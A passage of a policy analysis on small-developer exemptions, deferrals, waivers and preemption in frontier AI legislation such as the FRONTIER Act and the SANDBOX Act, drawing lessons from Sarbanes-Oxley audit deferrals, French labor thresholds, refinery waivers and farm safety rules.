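
Congress could deal with B's case by applying incident reporting and emergency orders to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, while keeping the 10^26 threshold for transparency reports, frameworks and audits. More companies would have to learn the rules and the Under Secretary would receive more reports, but a company without incidents would have little to do. This would cost much less than lowering the threshold for every duty.

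### Detection costs and unclear definitions

Before companies can report incidents, they must pay for software to detect them and for somebody to read the alerts. This cost is mostly fixed, so it falls more heavily on small developers. The reporting laws avoid this problem by not separately requiring small developers to look for incidents. Unfortunately, the reporting deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident or has good evidence of one, so a start-up that keeps no logs might never have to report an incident that a careful competitor would find and have to report.

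The basic controls proposed for model weights would also help detect incidents, because access logs can reveal a theft. They would not detect every loss of control, which may need more specialized monitoring. A small developer should have to keep access logs and investigate clear signs of trouble, but probably should not have to run a full-time monitoring team.

Unclear definitions are harder to fix. The FRONTIER Act counts "loss of control" as an incident but does not define it. If an AI agent ignores a stop command for ten seconds, Heron could reasonably think it has either lost control of the model or found a software bug. California's injury requirement is much clearer, but it means the warning comes later.

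Because fines can reach $1 million a day, Heron might report every bug, and the Under Secretary must review every report. The office could publish examples of events that do and do not count as incidents. Congress could also extend the bill's good-faith defense, which covers only false statements, to a company that reasonably decided an event was not an incident. Since developers can amend their reports, Heron could send a few sentences within 72 hours and add details later.

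### How many exceptions are too many?

If every useful safety duty becomes an exception to the exemption, a small developer is no longer exempt. This risk is greatest when the exceptions are worded generally. A clause that kept in force any duty "necessary for public safety" could restore the framework and audit requirements, since both exist to protect public safety. Congress should instead name each duty that still applies.

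The numbers assumed here suggest that a short list would leave most of the relief in place.

| Duty for Heron | Yearly cost | Share of the $2 million cost of full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and urgent warnings | $50,000 | 2.5% |
| Basic controls and access logs | $150,000 | 7.5% |
| Truthful statements and whistleblower protection | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Emergency orders, if none is issued | Zero | Zero |
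| Total | $200,000 | 10% |

Heron would keep about 90% of its savings. If the list included the $1 million security program instead of the basic controls, Heron would keep less than half. Real costs could be higher, especially if regulators added to the reporting form. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary require additional information in incident reports, so Congress could limit the form for small developers to the facts an emergency team needs.

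Food-safety regulators can withdraw a small producer's exemption when a problem appears. With frontier AI, that would often be too late once a model's weights have been stolen or published, so the basic controls and reporting duties should apply before any sign of trouble.

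## What happened when other industries exempted or deferred small firms?

Governments have spared small firms from costly rules in many industries, sometimes for long enough to see the effects. The best-studied case is an American rule on company audits, which regulators postponed for small companies for seven years before Congress exempted them permanently. French labor law bases its exemptions on the number of employees, small refineries can apply for relief from American fuel quotas, and American farm rules include an exemption that officials can withdraw.

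| Rule | Who gets relief | Form of relief | What still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's report on financial controls (US) | Public companies with less than $75 million in shares held by outsiders | Deferral from 2003, permanent exemption from 2010 | Managers' own assessment of the controls |
| Labor rules that start at 50 employees (France) | Firms with fewer than 50 employees | Exemption for as long as they stay below 50 | Labor rules for firms of every size |
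| Renewable-fuel quotas (US) | Refineries producing under 75,000 barrels a day | Temporary exemption, with extensions for hardship | No safety exception, because the quota is not a safety rule |
| Produce safety rules (US) | Small farms | Later start dates, and an exemption that officials can withdraw | Labeling, records and a yearly check of eligibility |

### Seven years of postponed audits

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other American companies. Section 404(a) requires a public company's managers to assess its internal controls, the procedures that prevent and catch errors and fraud in its accounts. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to test those controls every year and give an opinion on them. The nearest equivalents in AI law are a developer's framework and its independent audit.

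The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) first proposed to apply section 404 to every public company for fiscal years ending on or after September 15, 2003. It then gave all companies more time, and gave the most to those with a public float below $75 million. Public float is the market value of the shares held by outsiders, which excludes directors and controlling shareholders. The dates come from *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) and the Government Accountability Office's *Internal Controls* (2013).

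| Decision | Small companies need an auditor's report for fiscal years ending on or after |
|---|---|
| May 27, 2003 | April 15, 2005 |
| February 24, 2004 | July 15, 2005 |
| March 2, 2005 | July 15, 2006 |
| September 21, 2005 | July 15, 2007 |
| August 9, 2006 (proposal) | December 15, 2008 |
| Later extensions | June 15, 2010 |
| July 21, 2010 (Dodd-Frank Act) | Never |

Companies above the threshold had to comply from November 2004. The permanent exemption came five weeks after the last deadline for small companies and covered about 5,500 of them, or 61% of all public companies. These companies never had to obtain the auditor's opinion, but their managers have had to publish their own assessment, starting with fiscal years that ended in December 2007.

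According to GAO, the SEC kept postponing compliance because of concerns about cost and whether managers and auditors were ready. Law firms now give similar reasons for the extra year before Illinois's AI audits. The SEC's concerns had some basis. The first companies to comply, in 2004, had to compete for a limited number of auditors who understood the new work, and regulators replaced the original auditing standard with a cheaper one in 2007. The case for waiting was weaker after that, but the deferrals continued for three more years.

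Gao and colleagues write that the first extension also raised expectations of more extensions and perhaps of an exemption. They cite two studies which found that small companies' share prices rose when the SEC announced more time. Few companies prepared. In 2009, the peak year, 435 of 6,285 exempt companies voluntarily obtained an auditor's report. That was 70% more than in 2008, probably because some companies expected the 2010 deadline to hold.

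### What the audits cost

Small companies paid proportionately more, as expected if much of the cost is fixed. Among companies that filed reports on their controls, the median audit fee in 2004 was 1.14% of revenue for those worth up to $75 million and 0.13% for those worth over $1 billion, according to RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* These fees cover the whole audit. Companies in the smallest group that did not file such reports still paid 0.79%, so the new duty accounts for perhaps a third of what the small filers spent.

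Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the $75 million line as a natural experiment, since companies just above and just below it were alike in most ways except that the smaller ones could delay compliance. He also used a similar delay for foreign companies with a float under $700 million. He found that Section 404 made companies report their earnings more conservatively but imposed real costs, and on balance reduced the market value of small companies. Gao and colleagues report that an earlier draft of his study found that small companies' audit fees doubled in the first year of compliance.

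A fall in market value is a reasonable way to judge a rule that mainly protects shareholders, because they bear the costs and get most of the benefits. It would be a poor way to judge a frontier AI law. If an audit at Heron, the invented start-up, prevented an attack on a hospital, Heron's investors would bear the cost of the audit while the patients got the benefit.

The cost of losing an exemption from the Sarbanes-Oxley audit requirement fell over time. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) cites a study which found that audit fees rose by more than 50% in the year of the change for companies that lost their exemption between 2004 and 2007, compared with about 8% for companies already covered. For companies that lost it between 2019 and 2023, GAO found a median rise of $219,000, or 13%, after a rise of $80,000 the year before. GAO's sample of 98 companies does not represent all public companies,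 and one biotechnology company expected its fees to double to $1 million. Still, the drop is large enough to suggest that estimates from the first year of a new audit requirement overstate its lasting cost. Estimates from the first AI audits in Illinois may do the same.

### What the exemption cost

The usual measure of bad accounting is the restatement, a company's correction of accounts it has already published. According to GAO, exempt companies made up 60% of all companies on average between 2005 and 2011 and almost 64% of those that restated, which is a small difference. GAO also cites a narrower comparison by the data firm Audit Analytics. Among companies that claimed to have effective controls, those without an auditor's opinion restated 46% more often than those with one.

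Later figures are mixed. GAO reports the SEC's count of companies that had to correct serious errors in their accounts for 2014 to 2016.

| Type of company | Needs an auditor's opinion on controls? | Average share with a serious restatement each year |
|---|---|---|
| Small | No | 2.5% |
| Medium | Yes | 2.7% |
| Large | Yes | 1.5% |
| Recently listed ("emerging growth") | No | 4.0% |

The recently listed companies did worst, but they are also younger, and young companies may make more mistakes with or without an auditor. The small companies did slightly better than the medium-sized ones. That could mean the exemption did no harm, or that errors went unnoticed because no auditor tested the controls. Counts of AI incidents will also leave out problems that nobody finds.

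*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some of them had bad internal controls that they neither disclosed nor fixed, and the paper estimates that this lowered their operating performance by $719 million, nearly twice the savings. It also estimates that a $935 million fall in the value of their shares came later than it should have. The two losses should not be added together, because a delayed fall in price mostly moves money from the people who buy the shares to the people who sell them.

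This is the best available evidence that an audit exemption can cost more than it saves, but it is not conclusive. The estimate depends on identifying which companies hid bad controls and working out what they would have earned if they had fixed them. *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of the earlier research, found that financial reporting seemed to have improved after the Act, but that research linking the improvement to the Act was weak and the Act's net effect on welfare remained unclear.

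### Companies that stayed below $75 million

The deferral gave companies a reason not to grow. To measure this effect, Gao and colleagues compared exempt companies with covered ones worth less than $150 million, before and after the SEC began to postpone the rule. The covered companies were a good comparison group because they had little to gain from shrinking. Until the end of 2005, a company that had crossed the $75 million line could become exempt only if its revenue and float both stayed below $25 million for two years. The data cover 6,946 company-years, from 1999 to 2001 and from 2003 to 2005.

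After the first deferral, the chance that an exempt company would still have a float below $75 million a year later rose by 8.5 percentage points relative to the comparison group. Exempt companies closest to that threshold, with a float of at least $45 million, cut their investment by 3.3% of total assets compared with smaller exempt companies, and they became more likely to pay cash out to shareholders. Gao and colleagues published the study in 2009 with the same main finding.

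Some of the methods companies used to stay exempt were cosmetic. The SEC measured a company's float on one day a year, the last business day of its second fiscal quarter, so a temporary fall in the share price was enough to keep the exemption. In a small sample of press releases, the share of bad news from exempt companies rose by 29 percentage points relative to covered companies in that quarter. Exempt companies also became less likely to report a rise in earnings that quarter, and their profits tended to recover in the next.

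A measure taken over a long period is harder to manipulate in this way. Under the FRONTIER Act's 36-month totals, for example, a developer cannot undo three years of spending by cutting back for one quarter. California's test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so it is easier to manipulate than a 36-month total but harder than a measure taken over a shorter period.

The companies probably had other motives besides avoiding the audit. Gao and colleagues suggest that managers may also have expected the SEC to use the same $75 million line for future rules, or wanted to keep auditors from looking too closely at how they ran the company. Expectations about future rules could matter for AI, because California, New York and Illinois already share the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and each new law that copies them gives developers more reason to stay below them.

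Gao and colleagues leave open whether society gained from the exemption on balance. A company that passes up a good investment to avoid an audit loses the profit on it, but thousands of other companies far below the threshold saved money without changing anything.

### An exemption that kept growing

Congress and the SEC later exempted more companies. In 2012, Congress exempted recently listed companies with less than $1 billion in annual revenue from the auditor's report for up to five years. In 2020, the SEC exempted companies with a float of up to $700 million if their annual revenue was less than $100 million. The SEC had in mind businesses such as biotechnology firms that spend years developing a product before they sell anything.

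That description also fits an AI research laboratory with rich backers and few customers. Low revenue is a fair sign that a biotechnology firm's accounts contain less to audit, but not that a laboratory's model is less dangerous, so the 2020 rule would be a bad one to copy.

National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework* (2026) describes a much wider exemption that the SEC proposed in May 2026. A company would need an auditor's report on its controls only if its float had reached $2 billion for two years in a row and it had been public for at least five years. The SEC estimates that about 81% of public companies would be exempt. The exemption would be far more generous to new companies than to small ones, because even a company worth $500 billion could be exempt for its first five years on the stock market.

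Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objected to the proposal in a letter to the SEC, arguing that it would make reduced duties the permanent default, while Congress had designed the 2012 relief as a temporary step toward full duties. The SEC had not adopted final rules when Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal* reviewed the public comments.

The SEC's defenders can reasonably argue that the stakes are small, because the 81% of companies that would be exempt account for only 6.5% of the total public float. Most of investors' money would remain in companies with full audits. Nobody can make the same calculation for frontier AI. Even if the smallest 81% of developers had only 6.5% of the revenue, their share of the risk would depend on what their models can do and how well the developers protect them.

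### The fiftieth employee in France

Many French labor laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees, so a firm with 49 that hires one more person must pay for the new legal duties as well as the new salary. If that cost is high enough, some firms stop at 49, and more firms end up just below the threshold than otherwise would, an effect economists call bunching.

Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied the population of French firms between 1995 and 2007. They built a model in which better-run firms grow larger, then used the distortion in firm sizes around 50 employees to estimate the cost of the laws that apply at that threshold. They estimated that the laws were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labor.

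Suppose each employee costs a firm €40,000 a year, and a 2.3% tax on the whole wage bill applies once the firm has 50 employees. Hiring the fiftieth brings the wage bill to €2 million and adds €46,000 in tax, so that employee costs the firm €86,000, more than twice as much as the forty-ninth. A firm with 500 employees already pays the tax, so one more employee adds only about €41,000 to its costs.

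The damage to the economy depends on whether wages can fall. An earlier draft by Garicano and colleagues, which used data from 2002 to 2007, estimated the loss at less than 1% of GDP if wages could adjust freely and more than 5% if they could not fall. Firms that stay small hire fewer people, and if wages do not fall to compensate, some workers end up unemployed. In the model, workers lost most, large firms lost a little, and small firms gained.

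These estimates measure only the distortion and the cost of the rules, so they do not show whether the benefits to French workers justify either. They also depend on the model's estimate of what firms would have done without the laws. But they illustrate how exemptions can discourage firms from growing, a loss that does not appear in any company's accounts. In frontier AI, the equivalent loss would be a capable challenger that holds back from competing with the leaders.

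### Refineries and the meaning of "extension"

The federal renewable fuel program requires American refineries to blend a set amount of renewable fuel into what they sell or buy credits instead. A small refinery produces fewer than 75,000 barrels a day on average, according to Sidley (2021), the law firm that represented three of them at the Supreme Court. Congress exempted all small refineries until 2011. It also let any small refinery petition the Environmental Protection Agency "at any time" to extend its exemption because of disproportionate economic hardship (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Holds Small Refineries Remain Eligible for Renewable Fuel Standard Exemptions*, 2021).

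The law did not say whether a lapsed exemption could be extended. Three refineries that had let their exemptions lapse later requested and received extensions, but a federal appeals court canceled them. On June 25, 2021, the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 6–3 in *HollyFrontier* and restored the extensions, according to *Supreme Court Sides With Small Refineries On Renewable Fuel Program Waivers*.

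Suppose a refinery was exempt until the end of 2012, met its quota for the next four years and then ran into trouble in 2017. The appeals court's reading would have barred it from ever receiving another exemption, but the Supreme Court's reading allowed it to apply in 2017 and in any later year. The relief began as a temporary exemption for a whole class of firms, but it now has no end date for any of them.

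A reasonable argument for this outcome is that hardship can occur in any year, and a refinery that tried to comply should not be worse off than one that never tried. The appeals court's reading would also have given refineries a reason to ask for an exemption every year, whether or not they needed it. But a legislature that wants relief to end has to write that limit into the law. For an AI waiver, this means setting a maximum total length and saying whether a developer can apply again after a gap. The FRONTIER Act addresses reapplication by letting a developer use its entry period only once.

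The refinery case is useful mainly as a lesson in drafting exemptions. Fuel quotas aim to change the national fuel supply gradually, so officials who exempt a refinery this year can hope to make up the difference next year. But if they exempt an AI developer from securing its weights and the weights are stolen, later requirements can't undo the theft.

### Small farms and risky sprouts

The Food Safety Modernization Act (FSMA) led the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to set standards for growing and handling fruit and vegetables. Smaller farms got more time to comply. For newer requirements on water used before harvest, the FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Produce Safety* lists compliance dates of April 6, 2026, for farms that sell more than $250,000 and up to $500,000 of produce a year, and April 5, 2027, for those that sell more than $25,000 and up to $250,000. The FDA averages sales over three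 years, much as the FRONTIER Act adds up spending over 36 months.

Sprouts grow in warm, damp conditions that also suit dangerous bacteria, so sprout growers had less time to comply than other farms and no extension for the water requirements, according to the Alabama Department of Agriculture and Industries. This public-safety exception to the deferral depends on the product rather than the size of the farm. An AI law could similarly give newly covered developers 90 days to publish a framework, except those about to publish a model's weights or those whose own tests have found a dangerous ability.

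The FDA also delayed routine inspections until spring 2019 to leave time for education and outreach, then began with large farms, according to an archived FDA page, *Produce Safety Inspections*.

Farms with modest food sales have a "qualified exemption" from most of the standards if they sell mostly to consumers or to nearby shops and restaurants. According to the Association of Food and Drug Officials' *Handout 18 Qualified Exemption* (2021), these farms must still review their eligibility every year, keep records that inspectors can examine, and show their name and full business address on the label or where they sell the produce.

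The FDA can withdraw a farm's exemption during an active investigation of an outbreak of illness directly linked to the farm, under the regulation in eCFR's *Withdrawal of Qualified Exemption*. It can also do so even if no one has fallen ill, if it finds that conduct or conditions at the farm make withdrawal necessary to protect public health and prevent or limit an outbreak. The FDA may first try a milder step, such as a warning letter, according to the Nebraska Department of Agriculture. A farm can ask for its exemption back if the outbreak turns out not to be linked to it, or once it has fixed the problem, according to AFDO's *Handout 16 Not Covered Activities* (2021).

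There is little public evidence on how often the FDA has withdrawn a farm's exemption, so the farm rules show how to write a revocable exemption but not how well one works. If withdrawals are rare, it could be because exempt farms are safe, because the threat of losing the exemption keeps them careful, or because officials seldom trace an illness to a small farm in time.

The address on the label is the most useful detail for AI rules, because officials must be able to find a farm to withdraw its exemption. The address lets investigators trace contaminated lettuce to its grower. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent for small frontier developers that keep their models in-house, so officials could not use a power to withdraw the exemption unless each of these developers at least filed a brief notice.

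### What changes when there are few firms and the harm is larger

The audit and labor studies could measure small effects because they covered thousands of firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American companies at the AI frontier. No statistical study could detect an 8.5-point change in the behavior of ten companies, so legislators will probably never have such evidence about a frontier AI exemption.

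Having few developers also makes some parts of regulation easier. An official who oversees ten developers can notice that one has stopped a training run just short of the threshold and ask why. The SEC could not have done this with 6,000 companies. For the same reason, waivers that would overwhelm a farm regulator are manageable for frontier AI, provided the office has people who understand the models.

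The larger difference is how much damage a single failure can do. Ge and colleagues estimate that unrepaired controls cost exempt companies $719 million over eight years. A single AI incident that meets the financial test for a catastrophic risk in the FRONTIER Act would cause more than $1 billion in damage. An exemption from accounting rules produces many modest losses, so a legislature can track the total and revise the exemption. An AI exemption might produce no losses for ten years and then a very large one, so ten years without losses would be weak evidence that the exemption was safe.

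Failures in the other cases can also be corrected afterward. A company can correct its accounts, a refinery can blend more fuel the next year, and a farm can clean its water supply after an outbreak, although that doesn't help the people who already fell ill. These cases therefore support deferring AI audits more than deferring security requirements for model weights.

Two findings carry over well to frontier AI. First, small companies pay more for audits relative to their size in any industry where much of the audit work doesn't shrink with company size, and the first years are the most expensive. Second, deferrals tend to be extended. When regulators and legislators postponed a duty because firms were not ready, they heard the same complaint at the next deadline, and firms had less reason to prepare after seeing the deadline move.

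### Is compute easier to hold below a line than headcount?

French firms bunch below 50 employees because they can choose how many people to hire. AI developers can control the compute used for a single model even more precisely. A company that planned a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations can stop at 9.9 × 10^25, a cut of 17.5%. If training methods improve threefold a year, as in the earlier example, the improvements would make up for the lost compute in about two months, whereas a factory that needs 60 workers and employs 49 may have to turn down orders for years.

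Outsiders can also check a firm's staff numbers more easily than a developer's compute total. Firms keep payroll and tax records for every employee, and it is clear who counts as an employee, except for part-time workers. A compute total is easier to dispute because the compute used for failed runs or for generating synthetic training data may or may not count.

A small French firm can stay at 49 employees for decades and earn a decent living, but an AI developer that stayed below a compute threshold would fall behind the leaders. Suppose the leaders start at 10^26 operations and their compute grows 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's median projection. After two years, a developer that kept every model just under 10^26 would have about a twenty-first of their compute. It could not lead the field, though it could follow efficiently, as DeepSeek and Moonshot have done. Crossing the threshold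 is also hard to undo. A company that has trained one frontier model is a frontier developer from then on, much as a public company that had passed $75 million found it difficult to regain its earlier status.

It is therefore easier to keep one model's compute below a threshold than to keep headcount below one, but harder for a company that wants to build the best models. The developers most likely to bunch just below a compute threshold are those a few months behind the frontier, who give up little by building a slightly smaller model.

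Whether developers keep training runs just below a regulatory threshold depends on how much crossing it would cost them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a small developer that crosses 10^26 operations takes on light duties, assumed here to cost about $50,000 a year, which is too little to justify redesigning a $100 million training run. Company B would become a large developer by crossing, so staying below would save it about $2 million a year. Bunching is more likely at the European threshold than at the American one, because every systemic-risk duty applies at once and $2 million is a fifth of the cost of a $10 million run.

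## How can deferrals and waivers defeat the purpose of the rules?

A developer can escape a duty even if its compute exceeds a threshold. Legislators may keep postponing the start date, or an official may waive the duty. Federal law may cancel a state duty before anything replaces it, and a company may arrange its ownership so that it counts as small. Even a deferral that ends on time can be too long if AI improves quickly.

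### Start dates that keep moving

The two best-known recent postponements concern "high-risk" AI systems, not frontier models. Under the EU AI Act, duties for systems such as hiring software were due to begin on August 2, 2026, and duties for AI in regulated products such as machinery on August 2, 2027. The Digital Omnibus became law in late July 2026, days before the first duties would have applied, and moved these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

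Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which covered automated decisions about matters such as jobs and housing, was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators delayed it until the end of June. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC said that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The original duties appear never to have taken effect. The delay gave opponents more time to replace the Act before companies had to comply, though it was not the only reason the Act was replaced, since xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over it.

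The usual defense of deferrals is that companies cannot prepare for rules that are still unclear. In Europe, the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The European Commission first proposed to start the duties once enough standards and guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The final law starts the duties on those dates whether or not the standards and guidance are ready, which makes planning easier.

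A legislature can always amend its own law, so no start date rules out another postponement. But it can limit the delay to the part of the law that isn't ready. If auditors have no standards to work with, the audit can wait while incident reporting begins. A narrower delay also leaves fewer companies with a reason to ask for more time. This matters because American regulators repeatedly extended the audit deferral for small public companies until Congress made it permanent.

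### Waivers under the SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz's proposed *SANDBOX Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would let a company request a temporary waiver of a federal rule so that it could test or sell an AI product. The bill is not specific to frontier models, and its application requirements do not limit waivers to small companies.

Waiver applications go to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who must forward them within 14 days to the agencies that enforce the relevant rules. Each agency has 90 days to decide and can ask for 30 more. If it misses the deadline, the director presumes that it does not object and may proceed. An understaffed agency's rule could therefore be waived after about four and a half months without anyone deciding that the waiver was safe.

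The director can also grant a waiver on appeal after an agency refuses it, and can submit applications when a waiver would advance the development or use of AI. The test for submitting an application does not include safety, although the agency must still weigh the risks when it reviews the application.

A waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for a maximum of about a decade, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes Program to Waive Federal Regulations*. The program would expire after 12 years unless Congress renewed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*.

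The bill sets safety conditions for waivers. An applicant must describe the foreseeable risks and explain how it will reduce them, and a waiver takes effect only once the company has signed an agreement containing those measures. The company must also report harmful incidents within 72 hours, according to Steptoe's *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion Could Significantly Advance Deployment of AI*. But the law firm notes that the bill expressly allows officials to revoke an initial approval only if the company breaks the terms. If researchers discovered a new danger while the company was complying, officials would have no express power to end the waiver.

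These conditions suit consumer products better than frontier models. The bill defines a health and safety risk as one that is "likely" to cause injury, death or serious damage to health. A catastrophe with a 0.5% chance of happening each year is not "likely" in the ordinary sense, so an agency could leave out that risk when it compares a waiver's benefits with its risks. The applicant's list of foreseeable risks could still include it.

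The SANDBOX Act covers agency rules, not duties that Congress writes into a statute. If both bills became law, a large developer could not use a waiver to escape the FRONTIER Act's duty to publish a framework. But it could ask for a waiver of the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for that framework, which might leave it free to publish a short, vague one.

Cruz says his program is "NOT a free pass" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz*). His case is reasonable when an old rule accidentally blocks a useful product, because a supervised trial can show whether the rule is still needed. The Coalition for Sensible Safeguards (2025), an alliance of more than 220 labor, scientific and public interest groups, wrote to congressional leaders about its "significant concerns" with the bill. According to Legilist's *SANDBOX Act* page, the bill's last recorded action as of May 2026 was its referral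 to committee on September 10, 2025. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

A similar program for frontier rules would be safer if an agency's failure to respond counted as a refusal and new evidence of danger could end a waiver. It also should not waive the cheap reporting and security duties that ought to apply to every frontier developer.

### State duties that end before federal ones begin

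The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that when Congress has displaced state laws, it has typically put a substantive federal rule in their place. The FRONTIER Act does this only in part. Section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but it would take effect before several of the federal duties do.

Section 9 of the July bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives shields any company that builds, trains or owns an AI model from state duties, unless the company only deploys the model. The bill's own duties apply only to frontier developers, a far smaller group, so section 9 also shields developers that the bill exempts from federal duties.

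For example, Utah State Representative Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, according to Keith. If the FRONTIER Act passed first, Utah could not impose these duties for catastrophic risks on company B, the hypothetical developer whose largest model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. B would have no federal duties either. This gap would exist however a court interpreted "new", because Utah's law would pass after the Act.

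The restriction on incident reporting is broader still, because it covers safety incidents involving any AI model. ARI warned that the bill, as drafted, could displace laws that protect patients and consumers. The wording supports that concern, although states could still enforce child-protection laws and general laws that do not target AI developers.

Existing state duties could also disappear. According to Rep. Trahan's office, section 9 is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A court might read the word "new" as leaving those laws in force, but if it followed the sponsors' intention, some developers would permanently lose their heavier duties.

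The software company in the earlier example, with $600 million in yearly revenue and $400 million in AI spending over three years, is large under California's test but small under the FRONTIER Act.

| Duty | Now, under SB 53 | If the FRONTIER Act displaces SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Yes | No |
| Risk assessments in reports on new models | Yes | No |
| Regular summaries of risk from internal use | Yes | No |
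| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours, once the federal channel opens |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Probably yes, under state law |

The company would gain a stricter incident-reporting deadline but would not need a framework until its AI spending reached $1 billion over 36 months.

The FRONTIER Act also has no clause that would lift its limit on state law if the federal duties ended. As *Congress moves at tech pace* warns, a court could strike down the transparency duties and leave that limit in place. The June draft had some protection against a permanent gap because its transparency and auditing duties and its limits on state law would all have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Trahan called the expiry date a "forcing function" that would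 make Congress revisit the law, in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, but the July text has no expiry date.

Supporters of preemption want one national rule. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade association CCIA, argues that inconsistent state requirements cost small businesses most and could drive some services out of particular states. The three existing frontier laws are similar enough that this cost is probably modest today, but it would grow if many more states wrote their own versions. Preemption would also stop states from requiring a framework from a start-up that Congress had exempted.

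That is a fair reason to shield a start-up from framework and audit duties, but a poor reason to shield it from incident reporting. Trahan herself told Hendrix that preemption "with no meaningful federal standard is a moratorium". Section 9 comes close to that for a developer that the FRONTIER Act exempts, such as B.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that replacing state audit, transparency and reporting laws with strong federal equivalents would be a reasonable compromise. Congress could apply this developer by developer, so that a state loses its power to impose a duty on a company only when that company is subject to the equivalent federal duty. If a court struck down the federal duty, the state's power would return.

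Trahan's planned rewrite may achieve much of this, because it would let state laws survive if they are more protective than federal law. A state duty on a developer that has no federal duty would seem to qualify. The new text should make this explicit and specify who decides which of two laws is more protective.

### Companies that rearrange themselves

The FRONTIER Act counts a developer's revenue and spending together with those of its affiliates. Laws usually define affiliates as companies linked by direct or indirect control, as California's SB 53 does, but the July bill mentions only control "through an intermediary".

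Suppose a software group with $30 billion in yearly revenue owns a laboratory that spent $1.5 billion on AI over 36 months and earned $20 million in revenue. Read literally, the bill treats the two as affiliates, and the laboratory as a large developer, only if the group owns it through an intermediary such as a holding company. Under direct ownership, the bill would count only the laboratory's $20 million, which is below the $50 million limit, and the laboratory would need no framework or audit.

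This looks like a drafting mistake. A judge might well read the definition to include direct control, because otherwise it would miss the most common kind of parent company. But judges can be reluctant to impose large fines when the wording is unclear, and a company facing penalties of up to $1 million a day would raise the point. Congress could fix the problem by writing "directly, or indirectly through one or more intermediaries". It should also define "control", because the bill doesn't make clear whether a company with a 49% stake and the right to appoint half the board would be an affiliate.

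The definition matters because a company could otherwise benefit from splitting itself up. Company C, the invented challenger, earns $300 million and spends $800 million on AI each year. Suppose it splits into a laboratory that trains models and a sales company that serves customers, and the sales company pays the laboratory $15 million a year for a license. The table shows the position three years later, after the laboratory has trained a new frontier model.

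| | C without the split | Laboratory | Sales company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has trained a frontier model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Revenue over 36 months | $900 million | $45 million | $900 million |
| AI spending over 36 months | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion | Close to zero |
| Status if the two are not affiliates | Large developer | Small frontier developer | Not covered |

If the law treats the two companies as affiliates, the laboratory has more than $900 million in revenue and counts as large again. A complete separation would get around even a well-written affiliate rule, but few investors would take over the laboratory and spend $800 million a year in return for $15 million. A more realistic danger is that a group of investors owns shares in both companies while none of them controls either.

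Selling the weights creates a different problem, because a company becomes a frontier developer only by training a model. Suppose Heron, the invented start-up, goes bankrupt and sells its model to a data company that has never trained one. The buyer could run the model and sell access to it without becoming a frontier developer. It would not have to report a theft of the weights, and the Secretary of Commerce could not issue a first emergency order against it. An order that bound Heron before the sale would also bind the buyer if the buyer counted as Heron's successor or assignee.

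The government might not learn that a small developer has sold a frontier model. A large developer must renew its registration by the date it transfers ownership of such a model, but small developers do not register.

Defining developers as companies that train models usefully excludes the many businesses that only use someone else's model. A law could keep that exclusion and still cover a company that acquires ownership of a frontier model with private weights. The buyer would take over the seller's duties on the day of the sale, and the seller would tell the government who the buyer was.

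Licensing is less of a loophole, since the developer must publish a transparency report unless its partner receives the model mainly to develop or evaluate it. If such a partner later sold the model, the original developer could argue that it had never released the model itself. The bill could close this gap by requiring the report before the first sale, no matter which company sells the model.

### What can change in 12 months

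How much a deferral gives up depends partly on how fast AI improves while it lasts. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the doubling time of this measure at roughly four months. If the doubling time is d, then after a deferral of length T the time horizon has grown by a factor of

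2^(T / d)

At one doubling every four months, the time horizon grows eightfold during a 12-month deferral. If the best model could complete two-hour tasks at the start of the deferral, its successor could complete 16-hour tasks at the end. That is close to the 20 hours a human expert would need for AISI's simulated network attack.

METR's figures from January 2026 give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 but only 89 days since 2024.

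| Length of deferral | Growth if doubling takes 196 days | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.4-fold | 1.7-fold | 2-fold |
| 12 months | 3.6-fold | 8-fold | 17-fold |
| 24 months | 13-fold | 64-fold | About 290-fold |

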